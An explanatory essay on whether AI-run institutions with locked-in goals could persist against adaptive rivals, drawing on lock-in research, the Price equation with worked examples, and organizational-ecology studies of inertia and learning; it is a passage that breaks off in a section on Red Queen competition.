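# Outside competition as a check on locked-in AI institutions

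## The question and the ideas it rests on

In writing about the long-term future, lock-in is a state in which some important feature of the world is very likely to persist for a very long time. Much of that writing concerns the goals of governments, companies and other powerful organizations. In the past these goals have drifted because leaders died and their successors wanted something else, staff looked after their own interests, and neighbors occasionally invaded. Some researchers think advanced AI could remove most of these causes, making it possible to build an institution that pursues the same goals for as long as it exists.

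Invasion is the awkward item on that list because it comes from outside, and discussions of advanced AI often skip over it. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an essay on whether one AI system or many will hold power, points out that people often assume whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) can lock in the advantage forever, leaving no rivals to worry about. Without that assumption, an institution with fixed goals has to live next to competitors that can change theirs.

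### What Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the most detailed case for lock-in, in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They argue that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that competently pursue almost any chosen values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They split the claim into three assertions, all of which take AGI as given:

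1. People could preserve a very detailed specification of values far into the future without losing any of it.
2. With enough investment, people could build AGI-based institutions that would very probably pursue those values competently and faithfully "until an external source stops them", or until the values themselves call for stopping.
3. With the backing of a large majority of the world's powers, economic and military, and with the means to defend itself, such an institution could carry on for at least millions of years.

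The claim about faithful pursuit covers what might go wrong inside an AI-run institution, meaning one where AI systems instead of people do the essential work, including decisions and enforcement. It specifies no time span, and it no longer applies once someone outside is strong enough to interfere, so it doesn't imply that AI alone makes institutions permanent. The claim that an institution could last millions of years applies only once most of the world's power stands behind it.

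Finnveden and colleagues claim that such an institution is feasible, and they say little about how likely anyone is to build one. They regard the arguments about preserving information and holding on to a dominant position as solid, and the argument about keeping AI systems loyal as somewhat less certain. They are especially confident that such an institution could last millions of years on Earth, because a civilization could survive that long in complete stagnation, giving up growth and new technology to avoid anything that might disturb its values. A world government could choose stagnation, but a state with ambitious neighbors might not be able to.

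Suppose an institution has fixed goals and loyal AI systems but holds only a tenth of the world's wealth and weapons. Others hold the rest, and some of them are adaptive rivals, which can change their final goals as well as their methods when that brings an advantage. Does the institution lose to them, or can it last?

Holden Karnofsky, whose blog series had argued that this could be the most important century in history, identified the same gap in 2021. *Weak point in “most important century”* lists things that have kept societies changing: aging and death, the turnover of generations, the limits of any government's control, natural events, and the wish to improve. Technology could plausibly reduce all of these, but Karnofsky thought competition between societies was much less likely to go away, because a government with complete control at home can still be attacked from abroad.

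William MacAskill briefly considers a country with rivals in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He writes that a single country could use AGI to lock in its own institutions even if no power dominated the world. Those institutions could last indefinitely if the country later came to dominate the world, or if it could "stably retain a share of global power", which would require keeping that share despite competition from rivals.

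### Why AI of about human level is enough

Finnveden and colleagues use "AGI" to mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They leave superintelligence aside, partly because human-level intelligence is easier to reason about and partly because they don't think their argument needs more than that.

Past institutions lost their goals because they had to work through people, who have goals of their own and eventually die, not because they lacked genius. An AI system with ordinary human abilities avoids both problems if its owners can copy it. They can fill every essential post with systems that share the institution's goals. They can keep copies in many places, so that no local disaster destroys them all, and use digital error correction to protect the stored goals from random damage. If they suspect that a system has drifted after years of experience,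 they can start an untouched copy of the original and ask for its opinion. MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, in place of the Supreme Court.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that immortality alone gives neither stable values nor a takeover of the world. Firms, clubs, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, and their values often change a lot. Software does not die either, yet it "consistently rots". This is a good objection to arguments from immortality alone. It has less force against Finnveden and colleagues, who rely mainly on resetting AI systems and having them check one another, which no city has been able to do with its officials. They concede that they cannot identify and exclude every source of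 drift.

Part of their case depends on the institution being dominant, as well as on human-level AI. Building AI systems that reliably pursue their makers' goals (the alignment problem) is hard, but Finnveden and colleagues think it gets easier for an institution seeking lock-in, because its loyal systems need not be as good as disloyal ones. A dominant institution could stop everyone else from using the disloyal ones. It could then use slow and wasteful methods, such as spending enormous effort on understanding each system's reasoning. An institution with rivals can't control which systems they use, so its own loyal systems have to be good enough to compete.

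### What counts as lock-in

*Here Are The Pathways*, a post on how lock-in might come about, uses "lock-in" for features of the world that stay stable for centuries, millennia or longer. Finnveden and colleagues mostly have millions of years in mind. They formally define a feature of the world as locked in at a certain moment if there was notable uncertainty before that moment about how the feature would turn out in the long run, and there is much less afterwards. The uncertainty is that of an imagined observer who has watched the histories of millions of civilizations like ours and still treats things like the weather as random.

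MacAskill imagines that in the 1950s Stalin had been able to train an AI that closely imitated his own personality, and had filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. The Soviet Union's long-run goals would then no longer depend on who succeeded him and what they wanted, so a well-informed observer could predict the regime's goals far into the future. But MacAskill attaches a condition to the regime's persistence, "absent external interference".

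Finnveden and colleagues avoid defining lock-in as a state that is almost impossible to change, as the philosopher Toby Ord does, because that definition requires deciding who is able to do what. This is unclear when the beings in charge, such as the copies of Stalin, have the power to hold free elections but no wish to.

A locked-in institution can still change. It is value-stable if it keeps the same final goals, those it pursues for their own sake, even as its beliefs, skills and methods improve. Stability is also relative to particular causes of change. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution's values could be stable against every cause except the decisions of certain people. Similarly, goals that no process inside an institution could alter might still be lost in a war.

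### What rivals can do

War is the most obvious danger, but not the only one. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) imagined powers that use some of their resources for art, play, friendship and other things that make life worth living, in competition with powers that care only about getting ahead. He expected the first group to end up marginalized or extinct unless they gave up the policies that held them back. Similarly, rivals can destroy any institution whose goals put it at a competitive disadvantage, outgrow it until it no longer matters, or induce it to change.

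Something like this seems to have happened when farming spread. Guive Assadi of the Centre for the Governance of AI retells the story in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so they were more numerous and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. Nobody was in a position to choose this outcome, and it is hard to believe that most people would have chosen it, because early farmers were worse fed and sicker than the people they displaced.

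Outside competitors can destroy an institution, as happened to Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. They can also outgrow it without attacking. In that case the institution keeps its land and people while the rest of the world gets richer and better armed.

Inducement needs more careful treatment, because an institution can change without changing its goals. Japan had almost completely suppressed the use of guns when an American fleet arrived in 1853, and its government then rearmed, presumably because it feared the well-equipped foreigners. If the government had kept guns out of Japan as a means to peace and order, it changed its methods but kept its goals. If it had wanted a Japan without guns for its own sake, it gave up a final goal, and only that kind of change would end a lock-in. A value-stable institution can still copy a rival's weapons, factories or management, as long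 as its goals don't forbid them.

An institution built never to change its goals would be safe from inducement only once it was finished and nobody could overrule it. People may keep the final say for a long time, and they can see when the institution is likely to lose. Bostrom suggests that powers which foresee losing may cut back on their costly activities before anyone overruns them.

### Surviving and having influence

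Whether an institution has lost also depends on what it was trying to keep. Bostrom distinguishes two senses in which competitors can beat a group. In the first, they gradually obtain the group's resources and it dies out. In the second, the group survives indefinitely, perhaps without shrinking, but its share of the world's population and wealth keeps falling. An institution's members can miss the second kind of loss because the institution is still getting richer. If its wealth doubles while the world's wealth grows tenfold, its share falls by four-fifths.

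Some of the Andamanese, in the Indian Ocean, still live by hunting and gathering. Assadi suggests that distance once protected such islanders, because farmers had no ships that could reach them. Their survival as hunter-gatherers is a success if the aim is to preserve a way of life, but close to a total failure if the aim is to shape the world.

Both standards are useful. A religious community that wants to be left alone only needs to survive, while an institution that wants the whole future to follow its principles needs a lot of influence. Finnveden and colleagues care most about "global value lock-in", which concerns only the values of powerful actors, so an enclave that lasts forever but affects nobody would not count. The two standards may be hard to separate, though, because Bostrom doubts that a group with an ever-smaller share of the world's resources could stop its competitors from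 eventually taking what it has left.

### Three possible answers

One answer is that competition always wins in the end, because an institution whose goals put it at a disadvantage will sooner or later be overtaken by a rival without that disadvantage. Hanson leans this way, doubting that any power will take over the world and adding that one which did would still meet alien civilizations in roughly a billion years. But Hanson also warns that central bodies strong enough to regulate competition could themselves freeze values. Even if competition always wins, change might not continue forever, since competition in a stable universe might settle on the fittest values and leave them in place without anyone having chosen them. Joe Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on “Can goodness compete?”* raises the worry behind this answer, that good values may be at an inherent disadvantage against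 "locust-like" values that favor only growing and consuming as fast as possible.

Another answer is that only a world monopoly is safe. Bostrom concluded this about powers that put anything ahead of competitive success. They can control what evolves within their own borders, but selection then acts among the powers themselves. His solution is a "singleton", a world order with only one independent decision-making power at the top. It could be a dictatorship, but also a democratic world government or a stable alliance of leading powers.

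The remaining answer is that lock-in can last among rivals. MacAskill thinks it could if there were a lasting defense advantage, meaning that holding territory or assets takes far fewer resources than seizing them. Finnveden and colleagues mention the possibility that AI systems will turn out to be equally good at gathering resources and winning conflicts whatever their final goals. Values would then mostly stop affecting who wins, so one set would have little tendency to drive out another.

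Assadi puts the disagreement in a form that allows a rough calculation. A world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong defense advantage could each keep competition from deciding the future. The chance that all three are absent is the chance that a world government never arrives, times the chance that strong coordination fails if there is no world government, times the chance that there is no strong defense advantage if the other two are absent. Someone who put each of these chances at one half would have to accept at least a one-in-eight chance of a future that competition shapes and almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi does not recommend any particular numbers, and the result is a minimum only for those who already accept that competition would decide the future if all three were absent.

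## When organizations evolve by natural selection

People who expect competition to shape the long-term future usually have something like natural selection in mind. A population changes by selection when some members survive, grow or multiply more than others. This clearly happens to organizations to some degree, since badly run companies go bankrupt and weak states have lost their land. It is much less obvious that selection is strong enough to push institutions in any particular direction over many generations.

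A population of organizations evolves by natural selection only if its members differ in some trait that correlates with success, and the descendants of successful members inherit that trait faithfully enough for one generation's gains to survive into the next. Companies differ a lot and some do far better than others, so most of the argument about whether they evolve concerns inheritance.

### The Price equation

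Around 1970 George Price, a former chemist who had taken up evolutionary theory, found an equation that separates inheritance from success. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it in essentially this form:

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \operatorname{Cov}(w_i, z_i) + \operatorname{E}(w_i \, \Delta z_i)$$

- $z_i$ is the value of the trait in parent $i$. For a trait that a firm either has or lacks, it is 1 or 0.
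- $\bar{z}$ is the average of the trait over the population, which for a yes-or-no trait is the share of members that have it. $\Delta \bar{z}$ is the change in that average from one generation to the next.
- $w_i$ is the relative fitness of parent $i$: its offspring's share of the new generation, divided by its own share of the old one. The average of $w_i$ is always 1.
- $\Delta z_i$ is the difference between the average trait value of $i$'s offspring and the value in $i$ itself.
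- $\operatorname{E}$ is the average over all parents. $\operatorname{Cov}$ is the covariance, the average of the product of two quantities minus the product of their averages. It is positive when parents with more of the trait tend to be fitter.

The covariance is the selection term. The other, the transmission term, covers every change that comes from offspring differing from their parents.

The equation follows from the definitions alone, so it holds for any two generations and predicts nothing by itself. Critics have compared it to a footballer explaining that the team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning football needs to know this. Researchers can't use the equation to settle whether organizations evolve, but they can use it to decide what to measure. For instance, *Quantifying the selective, stochastic, and complementary drivers of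 the institutional evolution*, a 2022 paper on online communities, applies it to changes in the communities' rules.

This analysis doesn't require parents to have offspring. Gardner allows members to have different weights, for instance because some are larger. If we weight countries by wealth and treat each one as its own successor, a country that grows faster than average has a fitness above 1. A state that kept its goals for a million years would contribute nothing to the transmission term, but its share of the world could shrink to almost nothing through the selection term.

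### A worked example

Suppose half the firms in a population have a trait that raises reproduction by 10%. If each firm without the trait has 100 offspring, each firm with it has 110, and the average across all firms is 105.

| | Firms with the trait | Firms without it |
|---|---|---|
| Share at the start | 50% | 50% |
| Relative fitness | 1.10 / 1.05 = 1.048 | 1.00 / 1.05 = 0.952 |
| Share after one generation, perfect copying | 52.4% | 47.6% |
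| Share after one generation, 5% of copies lose the trait | 49.8% | 50.2% |

With perfect copying, the transmission term is zero. The average of $w_i z_i$ is 0.5 × 1.048 = 0.524, because firms without the trait contribute nothing to it. Subtracting the product of the averages, 1 × 0.5, leaves a selection term of 0.024, so the trait's share rises by 2.4 percentage points.

Now suppose that 5% of the copies made by firms with the trait lose it. For these firms $\Delta z_i$ is −0.05, and for the rest it is 0. The transmission term is 0.5 × 1.048 × (−0.05) = −0.026. Adding the selection term of 0.024 gives about −0.002, so the trait's share falls by roughly a quarter of a percentage point, even though the trait helps every firm that has it.

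If losses continued at this rate, the share would settle at 45%. At that point a firm with the trait leaves 1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045 faithful copies, which equals the population's average growth. Above a loss rate of about 9%, firms with the trait would leave fewer faithful copies than their competitors leave offspring, and the trait would die out despite its 10% advantage.

### Why corporations may not evolve

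In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used this kind of reasoning against the common claim that limited resources and competing actors who pass on their characteristics are enough to produce selection pressure. He asks how much pressure they produce. Corporations compete, fail and occasionally spin off new companies, but much of a corporation's character comes from its senior people, and a spin-off cannot get a copy of the chief executive. If little of a firm's character survives four generations of spin-offs, the effects of selection cannot accumulate for longer than about four generations.

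DNA copies itself with about one error per hundred million bases per generation. This accuracy gives a gene with a 3% advantage time to spread through a population, which takes 768 generations in Yudkowsky's example. Another gene that depends on it can then spread too. He estimated that corporations, even if they copied themselves perfectly, would have gone through ten generations at most.

Bankruptcy makes the surviving firms more competent on average. Yudkowsky compares this to the night sky, where short-lived stars are less likely to be visible. A long-lived star doesn't make future stars burn longer. He attributes the complicated features of corporations to human intelligence. People come up with designs that would take a thousand yes-or-no answers to specify, and whether the firm went bankrupt adds only a handful more.

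This convincingly explains why nobody finds firms with intricate features that no one designed. It is less reassuring for an institution with fixed goals, which could lose without its rivals evolving anything intricate. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post raised this with the example of machines that copy themselves until a built-in switch stops them. If one machine lost the switch, its descendants could overrun everything else after a single step of selection. The commenter also mentioned Hanson's idea of space colonizers that burn through shared resources, where a type that starts out very rare could still end up dominating the frontier.

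In *The Firm as an Interactor*, the economists Hodgson and Knudsen (2004) use Price's distinction between two kinds of selection. Subset selection only removes some members of an existing group, as when a shopper picks apples from a stall. In what they call successor selection, a new generation inherits from the old. Yudkowsky's argument is about successor selection over many generations. Whether a particular locked-in institution outlasts its present rivals is mostly a matter of subset selection, which only requires the institutions to differ and stay as they are.

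### Routines as inherited material

Twenty-five years before Yudkowsky's post, the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter had proposed that what firms might inherit is routines. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), they explain a firm's behavior by its routines, which are its regular ways of hiring people, running machines, restocking shelves and so on. Much of the knowledge in a routine is tacit, meaning that the people who have it could not fully explain it.

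A firm that opens a second plant can use the first as a template. It moves a few experienced people across and has them train the others, so nobody needs to understand the whole system. Nelson and Winter regard this as copying that costs money, takes time and sometimes fails. They quote the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who watched an imported bulb-blowing machine in Hungary fail for a year to produce one flawless light bulb, while an identical machine was working in Germany.

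Routines also change when no one is trying to copy them. If the only person who knows how to do a job leaves, the successor reconstructs it from whatever clues remain, and the routine mutates. Random changes to a complicated system usually do harm, so surviving firms tend to resist them, even some that look like improvements. This resistance is one source of structural inertia, which means that an organization's core features change slowly compared with its surroundings.

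A competitor has a harder time copying the routine because it has no template to check when something goes wrong. Sometimes taking the product apart is enough. Otherwise, Nelson and Winter suggest hiring away the people the original firm would have sent to its own new plant. This kind of copying is emulation, which changes a population because members adopt the practices of successful rivals, without any being eliminated. It partly answers Yudkowsky, since a good practice can spread through an industry without any firm having offspring.

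Hodgson and Knudsen concede that routines are far less durable than genes and are copied far less accurately. They still think routines last long enough to play a similar role, with firms carrying them and the success or failure of those firms determining which routines survive.

Whether routines or whole institutions evolve matters a great deal for lock-in. An institution with stable values can adopt a rival's methods, so the spread of routines doesn't threaten its goals and may help it keep up.

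### Bankruptcy as a backstop

The essayist Gwern Branwen asks why the best firms do not clone themselves and take over one industry after another, given that firms have large and lasting differences in efficiency. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* gives much the same explanation as Yudkowsky. Firms vary and undergo selection, but they can't replicate, and a division spun off from a great company may have none of what made the parent great. Branwen thinks that, leaving new technology aside, the average corporation is hardly more efficient than its counterpart of 50 years ago.

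In this account, selection is still useful as a check on other kinds of learning. People inside a firm learn quickly by aiming at targets such as the number of daily users, but the targets may be wrong. Eventually the firm has to make a profit or go bankrupt. Bankruptcy is a very poor way to learn, because it is a single yes-or-no result of billions of decisions and doesn't show which ones were mistakes. But it depends on what actually happened, so a firm can't escape it by meeting the wrong targets.

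Branwen illustrates the two levels with a 2018 experiment at the AI company DeepMind, which trained 30 AI players at capture the flag in a video game. Each player learned from points scored during the matches. Points came often, which made learning fast, but a player could collect plenty of them and still lose. So the researchers also compared the players by matches won and replaced the weaker ones with altered copies of the better ones. This second step could change what counted as a reward for a player.

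Markets lack most of that second step. A firm with the wrong targets may shrink or close, but an altered copy of a better firm does not automatically take its place. The problem is worse for an institution with fixed goals, which could be excellent at learning how to reach them and still be at a disadvantage because of them. Outside competition could make the institution poorer or destroy it, but could not correct its goals.

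Selection might also take a long time. Sears, the American department store chain, took decades to fail. Branwen notes that large cultures rarely die out and mostly last for millennia, while constantly taking up new fads, stories and technologies. Selection that happens so rarely has trouble even removing the errors that build up in between, let alone producing improvements. The same is probably true of states, because there are few of them and they rarely disappear.

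### What changes when staff can be copied

These arguments all assume that organizations consist of people. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes up Branwen's puzzle in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) and argues that AI staff would remove the obstacle to replication. A company could copy its best engineer, including the engineer's skills, judgment and tacit knowledge. It could also copy a team that works well together, and eventually use the whole organization as a template for new ones. In Polanyi's story, the light bulb machine would arrive in Hungary with exact copies of the people who ran it in Germany.

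Patel is only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work. Its claim that staff can be copied exactly is one of its safer ones, since people already copy software exactly. But a firm can't copy its customers, licenses, factories or land that way, and a state can't copy its territory. New branches would still cost a lot of money, even if they were much more like the original.

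In the worked example, this would move the population from the bottom row of the table to the row above. The trait's share would rise by 2.4 points in a generation instead of slipping back. The selection term might also grow, because a firm with an advantage could expand into other industries much faster than it can today. Generations might get shorter too, if starting a new firm no longer took years of hiring and training.

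Copying might not become equally easy for everyone. Patel expects intellectual property to become more valuable, because a carmaker could match the skills of a rival's engineers but could not get the rival's trained driving model, or the data behind it, without stealing them. If so, owners would copy their own organizations almost perfectly, while outsiders would still have to guess how those organizations work. Selection would then matter more relative to emulation, and an institution would find it harder to keep up by imitating its rivals. However, a stolen AI system works as well as the original, which was never true of a factory routine, so a lot depends on how well firms and states guard their systems.

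Copying would also affect selection inside organizations. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism*, a 2026 paper on institutions and resource use, splits the selection term into selection between groups and selection between individuals in the same group. The two can conflict, because competition inside a group may reward selfishness while competition between groups often rewards cooperation. For firms that employ both people and AI systems, Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, similarly uses separate terms for selection among the people, selection among the AI systems and the interactions between them.

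If all staff were identical copies, selection would have no variation to act on inside the organization, and the equation's term for selection at that level would be zero. Selection would then act only between organizations, much as it acts on whole animals whose cells share one set of genes. In practice, some variation would return as the copies specialized and learned different things.

Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, gives some mathematical support for the idea that better inheritance makes selection more effective. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each lineage receives. Fitness in the model is this allocation of computing power. Without further assumptions, average fitness need not rise and can even fall toward zero, because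 a successful system may design poor successors.

Harris then assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every system has at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself, roughly one whose line of descendants stays just like it. Under these assumptions, the population's fitness converges on the highest value it can reach. The model describes programs and leaves out communication between them, so applying it to companies or states is speculative. But if the result carries over, the techniques that let an institution preserve its character would also make it easier for selection to pick out the fittest institution.

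### Error correction and the supply of new variants

Digital error correction makes such exact preservation possible. Finnveden and colleagues describe the simplest version, storing the same data several times and taking the majority value. If each copy of a stored digit has a 1% chance of damage, the majority of three copies is wrong about 3 times in 10,000, and the majority of five about once in 100,000. More efficient codes can make the chance of error in a long message as small as anyone likes while increasing storage by only a constant factor.

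The same approach works for computation. An institution can run each step on several machines and pass on the most common answer. Finnveden and colleagues note that a calculation with $n$ steps then needs roughly $n \log n$ operations, which is feasible even when $n$ is enormous. All this assumes that the data are digital and that errors strike independently, so the approach fails if a meteor destroys the whole computer.

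Error correction can't guarantee that a system that keeps learning will interpret its stored goals the same way over time. For drift that is effectively random, Finnveden and colleagues suggest another vote among many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds, but a vote can't correct drift that pushes most of the systems in the same direction.

To the extent that these methods work, they remove the variation that natural selection needs. Yudkowsky discusses a proposal to encrypt the instructions of self-copying machines so that one wrong digit would scramble the whole program. Such machines would hardly evolve, however many copies they made, because the copies would hardly differ. The final goals of an error-corrected institution would hardly evolve for the same reason.

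New kinds of institution would then have to come from elsewhere, such as people or AI systems designing one deliberately, new founders starting one, or an adaptive rival rewriting its own goals. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper on natural selection and AI, argues that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct it more. It compares the development of AI to domestication, where the breeder selects for traits such as docility. New institutions would similarly reflect what their founders wanted, which may not help the institutions compete.

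A better design doesn't guarantee success either. Yudkowsky mentions that a genetic mutation with a 3% advantage has only about a 6% chance of spreading through the population. Most helpful mutations disappear by chance while they are still rare. A wealthy founder could avoid much of this risk by starting with many copies of the organization at once.

### Do the two effects cancel out?

Exact copying makes selection stronger, but it also removes random mutation, which leaves selection with less variation to act on. Better copying speeds up the sorting of existing institutions, while the lack of mutation matters mainly after that sorting has finished, so the two effects do not even roughly offset each other.

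With the 5% loss rate, the population in the worked example stays varied forever but does not improve, and the useful trait's share remains at 45%. With perfect copying, that share climbs toward 100%. Harris derives a version of the biologist Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which says that without mutation, average fitness rises in each generation by the variance of fitness divided by its mean. In the example, the increase is 0.0025 / 1.05, or about 0.0024, raising average fitness from 1.05 to 1.0524. As the population becomes uniform, the variance falls to zero and selection stops.

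Error correction can't rescue a fixed-goal institution if a rival with an advantage already exists. The institution may even be worse off than a human-run one with the same handicap, because AI-run competitors could keep their advantages, while human-run competitors keep losing theirs as founders retire and new branches turn out unlike the old ones.

The lack of mutation protects a locked-in institution more when no existing rival has an advantage. Nothing better will appear by accident, so the institution is safe until somebody designs something better. But one adaptive rival could be enough to keep producing new variants. If every powerful institution fixed its goals and prevented anyone from founding a new one, selection would eliminate the weaker ones until it had no differences left to act on, and the remaining goals would stay in place.

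The institution itself loses very little by giving up random mutation, since most mutations are harmful and firms owe their complicated features mainly to design. It can also produce useful variation on purpose. Patel imagines a firm that runs an evolutionary process on its own departments, giving more money and computing power to those that perform well. A value-stable institution could do this with its methods while keeping its final goals out of the experiment. If its rivals do the same, and the best methods leak from one to another, their methods will become more alike. Selection would then act largely on differences that come from what each institution's goals require or forbid.

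## Whether selection rewards organizations that change

An adaptive rival threatens a locked-in institution only if changing helps organizations compete. But sociologists who track changes and failures across whole populations of firms have found cases where firms became more likely to fail just after overhauling themselves. Some of these researchers think selection favors organizations that stay as they are.

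### Hannan and Freeman's theory

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman gave the best-known version of this argument in 1984. They explained structural inertia as a side effect of qualities that help organizations survive. The argument has three steps:

1. Selection favors organizations that are reliable and accountable. A reliable organization delivers about the same quality every time, and an accountable one can show how it spent its money and reached its decisions. Customers, investors and courts may care more about this than about efficiency.
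2. Reliability and accountability require reproducible routines. The organization needs nearly the same roles, rules and lines of authority tomorrow as today, whoever happens to be at work.
3. Reproducible routines are hard to change. Staff know the existing ones, take them for granted, and have careers and budgets that depend on them.

So selection favors organizations with a lot of inertia, even if nobody wants inertia for its own sake. A bank that rewrote its lending rules every month might find better ones, but its depositors would probably leave, or its regulators step in, before it did.

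Reorganizing is also dangerous in itself. An organization that has dismantled its old routines but hasn't finished building new ones is about as unreliable as a new firm, and new firms often fail. Hannan and Freeman added that leaders in a very uncertain world can't tell which changes will help, so their attempts to adapt may be little better than random.

The theory applies mainly to four core features: an organization's mission (its stated goals), its forms of authority, its core technology and its broad marketing strategy. Most other features, such as the number of management layers or the way departments share information, are peripheral. Hannan and Freeman expected organizations to change peripheral features often and fairly safely, and core features rarely and at much greater risk. They thought the mission was the hardest to change.

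If they are right, an institution that refuses ever to change its mission gives up a kind of change that few organizations manage well anyway. But "mission" here means the purpose an organization states to its backers, which may differ from its final goal. A newspaper that switches from party politics to general news has changed its mission, even if its owner wanted profit all along.

Twenty years later, Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll restated the argument in formal logic in *The evolution of inertia* (2004). Their main theorem is that median inertia rises over time in a closed population, one that no new organizations enter. This can happen without any organization becoming more rigid. Suppose half of a group of firms are flexible and fail at 10% a year, while the other half are rigid and fail at 5%. After ten years, about 35% of the flexible firms and 60% of the rigid ones remain, so rigid firms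 make up 63% of the survivors.

Hannan and colleagues also showed that selection favors inertia more strongly when organizations are intricate and opaque. In an intricate organization, changing one unit forces a chain of changes in others. In an opaque one, the people in charge can't see these connections, so they start reorganizations that take much longer than they planned. An earlier working paper, *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change Revisited III*, includes a related theorem that selection favors inertia more when organizations have less foresight about the consequences of change. Both results depend on the assumption that reorganizing raises the risk of failure, and researchers can check that assumption.

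### What happened to organizations that changed

Terry Amburgey, Dawn Kelly and William Barnett (1993) studied records of 1,011 Finnish newspaper organizations covering 193 years. A newspaper's risk of failing rose immediately after a major change, then declined over time. The size of the risk also depended on the newspaper's age.

They also found that a newspaper that made one change was more likely to make another of the same type, but that this effect faded as the newspaper fell out of the habit of changing. If a serious competitor appears, an institution that has long had no rivals may have to make its first big change in generations, without any recent practice.

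The newspaper study supports Hannan and Freeman's claim that reorganizing is dangerous, but not the stronger claim that rigid organizations do better in the end. A temporary risk can be worth taking if the organization is better off afterwards. Such a risk matters less to an institution that hopes to last a million years, provided it survives the transition.

Heather Haveman (1992) studied savings and loan associations in California between 1977 and 1987 and found that moving into new markets could improve their finances and chances of survival. These associations took deposits and lent the money mostly to home buyers. Around 1980, high interest rates and new laws disrupted this business, because the associations were earning low fixed rates on old mortgages while paying depositors much more. The changes that helped tended to build on skills the associations already had.

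These two studies are compatible. The savings and loans had lost the conditions that made their old business work, so not changing was also dangerous. They also moved into related lines of business, so they had less to relearn.

The rest of the evidence is mixed. Some researchers have found no increase in failure after organizations changed, and the distinction between core and peripheral features has held up in some populations but not in others. It's hard to tell whether change causes failure, because organizations that reorganize are often already in trouble. A newspaper that is losing readers may change its content and then close anyway.

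None of this shows what happens when an organization gives up its final goals. Most of the newspapers and lenders presumably wanted to stay in business and make money both before and after they changed, so they adapted only their methods.

### March's model of a closed organization

An organization can also fail because everyone in it comes to believe the same things. The organizational theorist James March (1991) used a simple simulation in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* to show how this could happen. He used "exploration" to mean searching and experimenting, and "exploitation" to mean refining and using what an organization already knows. Exploitation pays off sooner and more reliably, so organizations that learn from experience tend to shift toward it and stop exploring.

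The simulated world has 30 features, each with a value of 1 or −1. The organization has 50 members, who start with random beliefs about these features, and an official code of beliefs, which starts out blank. Two things happen in each round:

- Members learn from the code. Wherever a member disagrees with the code, the member adopts the code's belief with a certain probability, which measures how quickly the organization socializes its people.
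- The code learns from members. It moves toward the majority view among those members who are right about more features than the code is.

Nobody in the model observes the world directly. The code can improve only by learning from members who disagree with it, but members also learn from the code, so fewer and fewer of them disagree. Eventually everyone agrees and learning stops, whether or not the shared beliefs are true. March found that the organization ended up knowing most when the code learned quickly and the members learned slowly, because slow learners kept their unusual beliefs long enough for the code to adopt the true ones.

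In another version, each feature of the world has a 2% chance of flipping in every round. The organization's knowledge then rises to a moderate level and falls back to what guessing would achieve. Once beliefs have frozen, they lose 4% of their remaining advantage over guessing in each round, so half of it is gone after about 17 rounds.

March prevented this collapse by replacing members. When each member had a 10% chance of leaving in any round and newcomers with random beliefs took the empty places, the organization kept a moderate level of knowledge indefinitely. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but some happened to be right where the code was wrong.

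An institution without rivals could decline like this for a long time before it noticed. Rivals would at least show it that something was wrong, by selling better products or winning battles. But the danger is probably smaller in reality than in the model, because real organizations can run experiments. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, an extension of the simulation, adds several realistic features and finds that experimentation helps a great deal if the organization doesn't overdo it, and that low staff turnover also helps.

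The model concerns beliefs about facts, so it gives an institution no reason to change its final goals. But it does show that if an institution tries to protect those goals by training its members hard to agree about values, the training could easily make them agree about everything else too.

### Being reliable and being best

March also asked how reliability affects an organization's rank among its competitors. Suppose each competitor's performance is a random draw from a bell curve. Against a single rival, an organization with a better average has more than an even chance of winning, however much its performance varies.

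Variation matters more when there are many rivals, because the winner has usually been exceptionally lucky. The table shows how well an institution that performs the same every time must perform to be as likely to come first as any one of its rivals, if each rival's results vary around an average of zero with a standard deviation of 1.

| Number of rivals | Performance needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
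| 10 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 1.7 |

By the same arithmetic, a predictable institution is very unlikely to come last. If it has ten rivals and always performs at their long-run average, it comes last only when all ten do better, which happens about once in a thousand contests. It comes first equally rarely. An organization that varied as much as its rivals would come last once in eleven contests, and first just as often.

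Whether reliability is an advantage depends on the institution's goal. A community that only needs to survive should benefit from predictable results, as long as rivals destroy only the weakest. An institution that wants to shape the world may have to come first in something, such as a race for a decisive technology, and steady, slightly above-average performance may not be enough for that. Customers may reward reliability, but a contest with one big prize rewards luck and risk-taking, which partly qualifies Hannan and Freeman's first step.

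### Competition as exercise

Rivals can strengthen an organization by forcing it to improve. A bank that loses customers to a competitor looks for a better way of working, and usually stops looking once its results are acceptable again. Its improvement takes customers from other banks, which then look for improvements too. Researchers call this Red Queen competition, a term from evolutionary biology. In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, the Red Queen tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can just to stay in the same place.

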